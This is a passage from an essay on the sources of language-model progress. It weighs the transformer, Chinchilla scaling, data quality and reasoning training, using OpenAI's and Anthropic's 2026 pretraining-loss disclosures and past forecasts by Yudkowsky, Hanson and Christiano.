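| Chinchilla's correction to the balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88%, and the gains from both depend on scale. Gundlach's team suggests that better data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations they didn't test could explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

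Better algorithms bring much smaller gains when compute is fixed at a small amount. According to Gundlach and colleagues, ten years of better algorithms might have brought only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over a decade of Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes the same comparison with figures from the study's first version. The ideas adopted between 2017 and 2025 would have brought about a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold at the compute developers actually used.

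The choice of starting point can even decide whether there seems to be any progress. If a company trained a bigger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without ever changing the design, Gundlach's team calculates that its gain over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at 2. A steady trend in algorithmic progress is therefore poor evidence that researchers are making discoveries at a steady rate.

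### How far the extrapolation holds

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 was about 6,000 times bigger. The total gain for 2023 is estimated for a compute level more than ten thousand times that of the largest run, so small errors in the exponents can change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the gain across that range.

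The comparison may also be biased in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. But the models read passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs perform as well as transformers early in a passage but worse later, so longer passages would probably have increased the transformer's lead.

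The 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction was calculated with the original constants in Hoffmann's formula, which Besiroglu's team later corrected. The corrected constants give a gain of about 2.4-fold, which would make the transformer's share of the total slightly larger.

Mixture-of-experts designs may be a third scale-dependent idea. Gundlach's team assigned them a fixed gain of 2, but Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

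### Faster estimates from benchmark scores

Estimates based on test scores are higher than those based on loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They assumed that the score depends on compute and on the quality of the methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b rises as methods improve. The study estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

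With k estimated from only twelve Llama models, the estimated improvement ranged from none to 50-fold a year. The first two Llama families gave estimates of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold. The formula also keeps k fixed, so it assumes that gains don't depend on scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they didn't have enough data to test it.

Progress looks even faster when measured by how long others take to catch up. A December 2025 analysis listed by Epoch AI covered models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of test performance, the analyst tracked the least training compute that had reached it so far and measured how quickly that amount fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold.

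A critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a huge amount of compute to make up for weaker methods. Almost any later model that matched them would therefore look efficient. The critic withdrew the objection because the median stayed at 16 without those two models and the average fell only to 44. A single pair of models can still produce an absurd rate, however. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay that a fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

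Matching an existing model is also easier than being the first to reach its level of ability. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the usual estimates leave out the compute that went into the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. The compute needed to match last year's models could therefore fall 16-fold a year even if progress at the frontier were much slower.

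Ho's own best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He finds it hard to see how algorithms alone could explain this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the compute needed would have fallen about a millionfold between them, yet their designs are not very different.

### Better data and many small improvements

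Some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from much better training text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it does. He describes 2022 to 2024 as years of largely scaling up models and data, but sees more recent signs that algorithms are beginning to contribute more, including reasoning training and changes to the attention mechanism.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim directly. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved results on ten fairly easy tests as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase.

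Making both changes together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period. This was again less than the product of the separate gains, which was 44-fold. All the recipes used transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest known change. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant, because much of it made large training runs possible. Bigger networks break down in ways that small ones don't, and fixing these failures brings almost no measurable gain in a small experiment.

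In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the published evidence. He credits the transformer with a huge improvement and everything else in the core learning algorithm with perhaps a tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. He sets aside improvements that are hard to express as efficiency, such as reasoning training and the ability to handle very long texts. He also separates out the engineering that fits a program to its chips, which takes constant work but has a ceiling because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

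Ignoring that ceiling can lead to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts their useful work from 60% of the maximum to 40%. If its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the company has also counted the new chips at full value. Byrnes suspects that something like this explains part of a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic gains are about fourfold a year.

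Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a program by Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to run, whereas training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account could explain the saving, so they don't confirm it.

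Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert, and readers challenged his tenfold figure. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the reader thought gave about a twofold gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the study covered only innovations up to the first half of 2023. Another reader thought that reasoning training should count as algorithmic progress because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it.

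The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, gives a closer look at small improvements. People compete to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the shortest time. They start with a transformer and speed up its training through successive changes. These include new ideas, such as the Muon optimizer, and ordinary engineering. One entrant gained 9% just by updating a software library.

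A reader of Byrnes's review looked for breaks in the trend and found the clearest one around the twelfth record, when entrants adopted a faster way to compute attention. Records brought larger gains before that point and smaller, steady ones afterwards. The reader posted a language model's summary of the analysis, so the details may be unreliable. But the general pattern fits Gundlach's results for the years after 2017, which show a few substantial improvements and many minor ones.

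The contest can't show whether any of these ideas is as important as the transformer. The model's size and target loss are fixed, so an idea that helps only at a thousand times the compute would lose. Because the contest measures time, it also rewards using the chips more efficiently, which a count of arithmetic operations would miss.

### Two readings of the transformer

These results support the missing-insight view in one important respect. If Gundlach's extrapolation is roughly right, the transformer contributed more than all the other innovations combined, even on a logarithmic scale. One would not expect this if, as Hanson holds, progress came from thousands of small insights. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures.

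Byrnes also draws a conclusion about takeoff. If people who adopt a new method soon get close to the best it can do, then a future paradigm won't need decades of refinement before it is powerful. He thinks the history of language models weakly supports this. He associates the premise with Christiano, an unlikely ally, who argued in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software and data of 2017, could have nearly caught up with that year's machine learning in about three years.

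The transformer was not a decisive insight by the definition used here. Its gain was modest in small models and about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. The training compute of notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain was worth roughly three years of growth, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a jump. If the comparison is with chip performance alone, which doubled every two years, the same gain would be worth about twelve and a half years and would just qualify as a jump. The transformer was a big step by either measure, but the first models built with it were still far below human generality. Most of its present value came later, as developers gave it more compute.

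For the same reason, a later discovery could have made progress more abrupt. If developers had kept scaling LSTMs until 2023 and only then found the transformer, it would have brought an immediate gain of about 352-fold on Gundlach's figures, equal to a little over four years of growth in compute. The extra compute would have been an overhang. Forethought argues more generally that a scale-dependent idea has a larger effect if people find it later.

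However, Forethought also argues that a larger advantage is harder to miss. Even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, so researchers probably would not have overlooked the architecture for long. An overhang can grow large only if the idea is hard to find for some reason other than weak early results, or if nobody tries it at scale. Either is possible in a field where large experiments are expensive and few companies can run them.

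The evidence also shows that the benefits of ideas and scale depend on each other, so it is misleading to ask which deserves the credit. The transformer's 352-fold gain would have been only about 77-fold if compute had stayed at its 2017 level, and the same compute used on LSTMs would have achieved much less. A method that divides the total into shares has to assign this joint effect to one side or split it by some rule. This is part of why Ho's team could give compute most of the credit while Gundlach's team traced most of the gain in efficiency to a single idea.

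Reasoning training may be another idea whose benefit depends on scale. Ho thinks it would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Once models were good enough, early reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the compute would have, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's list. Nobody has measured how that gain changes with scale as carefully as Gundlach's team did for pretraining. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows, but calls the evidence suggestive and not conclusive.

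## What the records of frontier models show

Controlled comparisons of old and new methods have mostly used small models, and they leave out reasoning training, the biggest change in how companies train language models since the transformer. Evidence about reasoning training must come from commercial models, whose developers publish test scores but seldom explain their methods. OpenAI's records are the most informative. Its models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining hardly changed. In 2026, their pretraining suddenly began to improve much faster.

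### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts with a pretrained model. A developer gives it a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as an equation to solve or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes several attempts at the problem, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Each attempt may run to thousands of tokens and include intermediate steps, false starts and corrections. A checking program then gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

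Training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. In a common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to grade the intermediate steps. Habits such as checking a result become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often.

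If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. For a model that solves it one time in ten, the chance is 57%. Reasoning training therefore depends on how good the model already is. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* cites evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute.

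Scaling up pretraining means training a bigger model on more text, mostly written by people, and correcting its prediction of every token. In reasoning training, the model learns from its own writing, and one reward may cover thousands of tokens, so it gets much less information from each token. But it can learn to write things that no person would have written, as long as they lead to the right answer. It also learns to use long written calculations well, so its developer can use more compute on each answer after training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge.

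### GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. (Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.) So if two models have the same pretraining loss but very different abilities, the difference must come mainly from what happened after pretraining.

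*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The index combines many tests into one score using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

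An earlier score table from Epoch AI shows a slightly smaller gap of 17 or 18 points, with three versions of GPT-4o between 128.3 and 129.8 and o3 at 146.8. The tables may differ because the scores shift when Epoch AI adds new results. Either gap is too large to be noise, since the upper limits for GPT-4o are all below 133 and the lower limit for o3 is about 144.

| OpenAI model | Release | Reasoning training | Score |
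|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | No | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 146.8 |

OpenAI's models gained 9.7 points in the 26 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, or about 4.5 points a year. At that rate, the 18 points between GPT-4o and o3 would have taken about four years, but they took eleven months. That put OpenAI about three years ahead of its earlier trend, which is too little to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. The estimate is rough because GPT-3.5's score could be off by several points.

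GPT-4.5 shows what more pretraining could do without reasoning training. In an interview quoted in notes titled *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for roughly a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a step would be tenfold. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-4. At that rate, an 18-point gain would take about a 40-fold increase in scale, and probably more, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of other improvements.

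Other companies' models don't always show such a large gap. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 139.3, less than three points above its V3 model of March 2025. But that version of V3 came out two months after R1 and may have benefited from it. A reader of *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* warned that developers may now aim the later stages of training at the abilities that tests measure. In that case, higher scores would overstate how much the models had improved at other work.

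### Epoch AI's check for a speed-up

The best score from any company on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and put the acceleration at 90%. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

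April 2024 was five months before the release of o1-preview, so if the date is exact, reasoning training can't have caused the change. But the date depends on the kind of line fitted to the scores. If scores jumped in late 2024 and then rose more steeply, a continuous line with one bend would have to bend before the jump to pass near the later points.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding on four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early results only, measured how badly the curve predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. This is a harder test than fitting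 a curve to the complete data, since a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This result held when the researchers used only the main releases from three large companies, and when they filled in values between releases so that companies with more frequent releases would not seem to progress faster. However, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the new rate of progress.

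WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not used reinforcement learning to train models for this kind of work. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to show a change. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reasoning training works best, so they are weak evidence of an equal speed-up in areas such as legal advice or management.

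The label "reasoning model" covers several changes that companies made within a few months. They trained models with more reinforcement learning, let them write out their reasoning, and used more compute for each answer. Epoch AI's study can show that progress changed when companies did these things, but not how much each one contributed.

### A new idea that could use more compute

Reinforcement learning is decades old, and AlphaGo Zero had used it to surpass every human Go player by 2017. OpenAI's advance was to make it work on a large language model across many kinds of problem. Early versions were weak. In November 2023, about ten months before the release of o1-preview, Reuters reported that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve some mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students.

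From then on, much of the improvement came from more compute. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased the compute for reinforcement learning by another factor of ten. A method that starts with a small share of a company's compute has a lot of room to grow. If reasoning training used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer could increase it a hundredfold before the two were equal. After that, it could grow only as fast as the company's total compute, unless pretraining shrank. A new idea can therefore bring a few years of unusually fast scaling even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

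Comparing companies helps to separate this from the general growth in compute. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, observed that the 2024 speed-up occurred in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, an increase about as large as OpenAI's. If more compute across the industry had been the cause, both companies should have sped up at about the same time. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic started large-scale reasoning training later, though others attribute its speed-up to help from coding agents.

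If nostalgebraist is right, scale mattered a great deal even within the new method. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that reasons before it answers, in February 2025, well before the company's trend changed. Apparently, Anthropic also had to use the method on a large scale to change the trend.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a more direct estimate of how much progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the pretraining loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted a formula of this form:

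index score = constant + a × loss of the base model + b × release date

The yearly gain that better text prediction doesn't explain, b, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress would have happened even if pretraining loss had stayed the same.

The other half of that progress was associated with lower loss. The formula doesn't separate the effects of ideas and compute in either half, since a later model with the same loss may have had more reinforcement learning, a better version of it or both. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. But if scaling pretraining explained all the progress, b should have been close to zero.

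### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, figures that companies had usually kept secret. They appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He described most AI methods as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data, and he wanted companies to use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance.

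OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it knows isn't on the internet, so a model can't have memorised it from there. The staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* called this test the best of its kind they had.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit and later estimated the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

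Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Better text prediction therefore does not explain OpenAI's progress in those years, even though OpenAI did more than any other company to popularise the idea that it drives progress.

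GPT-4.5 makes the acceleration look less sudden. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so OpenAI had already reached that loss in February 2025 with a very large model. OpenAI then went back to base models with a higher loss. The flat line before 2026 is therefore partly a result of which models the company chose to sell. A graph of the lowest loss reached so far would show a smaller break.

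The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test code was small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for this. Suppose the new method produces 10% fewer tokens from the same code. A model that predicted the code as well as before would then have a loss per token about 11% higher. A loss of 0.5 would rise by about 0.055, enough to hide more than two years of progress at METR's earlier rate. This would make the early trend look too flat and the later acceleration too large.

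Another worry is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's test more than on other text. Ivanov found that this made little difference among open-weight models, whose scores on code, web pages and other writing were closely related.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls as a power of compute. Steady growth in compute should therefore bring a smaller fall in loss each year.

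The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a sense of the size of this effect. If a developer divides compute well between parameters and text, then:

loss above the minimum ≈ constant × compute^−0.18

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which would cut the reducible part of the loss by about 22% a year. Starting from Chinchilla's 0.157, that part would fall by 0.035 in the first year, 0.027 in the second and 0.021 in the third.

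By the same formula, the speed at which loss falls at any moment is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in compute. To make loss fall seven times as fast, a developer whose compute had been growing 4.1-fold a year would have to increase it by a factor of 4.1^7, or nearly 20,000, each year. No company could add compute that fast. Better methods could supply part of the increase, but they would have to improve at an extraordinary rate.

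This calculation assumes that OpenAI's pretraining had been growing at the usual rate before 2026. If it had stalled, a return to normal growth would look like a sharp acceleration.

### Two years of research applied at once

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks METR should have included a stall followed by a recovery among its explanations for the bend in its graph. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend, it had a new model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary improvements together. It then had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had needed and used them for several larger runs in quick succession. Gw doesn't claim to be certain of this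 but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

METR's lines support much of this account. Suppose the stall lasted from February 2024 to February 2026. At METR's two rates, the loss would have fallen by about 0.044 in those two years and by about 0.117 in the next nine months. The average over the whole period is a little under 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate instead of seven times. The earlier rate also includes the stalled years, so the real change may be smaller still.

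The improvements that OpenAI stored up would still have been at least partly in method. They may also have been in data, which mattered more than changes to the model in Patel and Han's small-scale tests. In Gw's account, the acceleration didn't require one remarkable discovery in early 2026, but it wasn't a result of compute alone either. The account also describes an overhang, in which unused chips made a set of new techniques more powerful when OpenAI combined them.

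Anthropic's record gives some further support to gw. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published the company's pretraining losses in reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, describes a curve that begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

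METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's account, since a company that had never stalled had less to catch up on. But if Anthropic did speed up, OpenAI's recovery from its own problems can't be the whole explanation. The two companies measured loss on different data, so nobody can compare their models on one graph.

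### Faster pretraining without a break in test scores

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sevenfold acceleration in early 2026 should show up in their test results. METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index. Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a research note of 5 December, which METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

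They also suggested that some models make better use than others of additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Two models with equal pretraining loss may give equally good quick answers, while only one improves much when it has room for a long calculation. Progress in using extra tokens can raise test scores when loss hardly changes, and the balance between this ability and quick answering has varied among OpenAI's models. Both indexes let models use a flexible number of output tokens, so they measure the two abilities together.

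The explanation fits what Kaplan says about Anthropic. According to Techkoll, he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capabilities, measured partly by the Epoch index, while loss barely changed. The explanation also fits the history of OpenAI's models, which improved through reasoning training in 2024 and 2025 and then through pretraining as well. METR's researchers had not shown that the two contributions happened to add up to a steady trend, which would be something of a coincidence.

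If they are right, a capability index can keep rising in a straight line even when what drives progress has changed. A gradualist can correctly say that abilities have risen without a sudden break in 2026. But the straight line doesn't show that companies are merely doing more of the same, because it would have looked much the same if they had introduced an important new method partway through.

### Anthropic's figures on training compute

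Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less. A reply there notes that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

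Training GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since then, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10^27 operations by 2026. A Claude model trained with 10^26 operations used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-3, but only a fifteenth of what that trend would imply. Anthropic's models are far more capable than GPT-3, and the increase in training compute looks far too small to explain all of the difference.

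The disclosure also casts some doubt on earlier estimates of algorithmic progress. Researchers who divide gains between methods and compute often have to guess how much compute a closed model used. If they guessed too high for Claude, they attributed too much of the gains to compute.

Kaplan nevertheless called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with the rest of what he wrote. Training one model takes only part of the compute a company uses. The company also runs experiments to find out which ideas work, and may use larger models to produce training data for smaller ones. An algorithmic gain can therefore be a result of using more compute, and dividing credit between algorithms and compute by looking only at the final training run would miss this. Sutton's lesson is about methods that make good use of growing computation, and a research programme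 that tests thousands of ideas on a growing supply of chips fits it fairly well.

Anthropic may not be typical either. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but acknowledged that it can't see their figures. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's own figures against its training logs, and the company has not disclosed which algorithms made its training more efficient.

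### Whether scale alone did it

These records contradict the literal claim that scale alone produced the progress since 2019. One OpenAI model scored 17 or 18 points higher on the Epoch index than an earlier one with about the same pretraining loss, and the gain depended on a kind of training that GPT-3 did not have. The records are consistent with a weaker claim, that progress came from general methods that work better with more compute. Reasoning training is such a method, and it needed strong pretrained models before it could achieve much.

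The sufficiency claim is harder to test. A large enough model trained only to predict text might have matched o3. The rough estimate from GPT-4.5 suggests this would take a 40-fold increase or more, which is expensive but finite. No company has published an experiment comparing the same budget spent on pretraining and on reasoning training, so nobody knows whether reasoning training was necessary or just much cheaper.

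Reasoning training only partly fits the missing-insight view. It was a new idea with a large effect, as the view implies, and people who said in 2022 that bigger language models would need something more were largely right about the next three years. But its benefits came in steps, as they would from a gradual insight. Scores rose by between four and seven points with each of o1-preview, o1 and o3, and a rival company apparently got a similar speed-up about a year later. One example can't show that the next important idea will arrive in the same way, but it does show that companies can absorb a major change of method without a leap from far below human ability to far above it.

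The 2026 fall in loss is harder to classify, because OpenAI hasn't explained what caused it. It may have come from bigger training runs, better data, many small improvements or an architectural change as important as the transformer. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. Bigger training runs would explain the fall if the new models lay on the same curve as the old ones, but if they lay well below it, OpenAI would have found better methods or data.

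## Forecasts and tests set in advance

People can read the records of OpenAI and Anthropic as a success for scaling or for new methods, partly because they already know how things turned out. A forecast with a date and a number makes this harder because it records in advance how likely an outcome seemed, which is what people most easily adjust afterwards.

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's median guess was that after five years automated solvers would be able to solve 10% of a broad class of the contest's candidate problems. He put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability, so anyone who had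 trusted the two men equally about AI and mathematics should then have given Yudkowsky's view about 67% and Christiano's 33%. But both had thought gold unlikely, and neither forecast depended on whether scale or a new idea would produce it.

Forecasters with excellent records have also been badly wrong. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked a group of them to predict the best model's score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters.

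### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky contains many opinions about the future of AI but few numbers. In 2023 a reader did a rough version of the same calculation by going through all 700 pages and asking, for each dispute, whose followers later events would have surprised more.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc's hand-written knowledge a promising start? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
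| Which comes first, AI or uploaded brains? | AI | Uploaded brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Will AI designs converge, so that laboratories can share improvements? | Very hard to imagine | Yes, as in most technologies | Hanson |
| Does AI need a great deal of hardware? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less than people think | Yes | Disputed |
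| How many insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Thousands, mostly small | Disputed |

The two men differed most clearly on hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Hanson later wrote that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". Yudkowsky's guess was about what is possible, so nothing has refuted it, but someone who relied on it would not have bought the chips that trained GPT-3.

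One commenter defended Yudkowsky by imagining that researchers in 2008 had the paper that introduced the transformer but no modern chips, and thought they would have got pretty far. Gundlach's experiments suggest they would have got less far than the commenter thought, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about eightfold in small models and grew with compute.

The evidence on human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero discarded that knowledge, while language models train on a large part of everything people have written. Readers also disagreed about the number of insights. Some cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, and others replied that GPT-4's design was still simple. Gundlach later estimated that the transformer contributed more than all the other innovations combined, which favours Yudkowsky.

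Memory was also an unreliable guide to what the two men had predicted. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled having argued that people have no "Car Design Cortex", and that a simple design should therefore generalise widely. The reviewer found only a weaker claim in the text, that human-level AI would be good at many things. Overall, the reviewer judged Hanson the narrow winner, though several readers favoured Yudkowsky. This verdict is little help in judging the missing-insight view, because the most relevant question, how many insights are needed, is among those still in dispute.

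### What believers in scaling expected

In a post from the end of 2011, quoted in *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg forecast "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". He meant a system that had learned essentially all of its basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. No single system did all this by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, caption images and control a robot arm, followed in 2022. Legg was right that learning would produce such systems, but his forecast was a few years too early.

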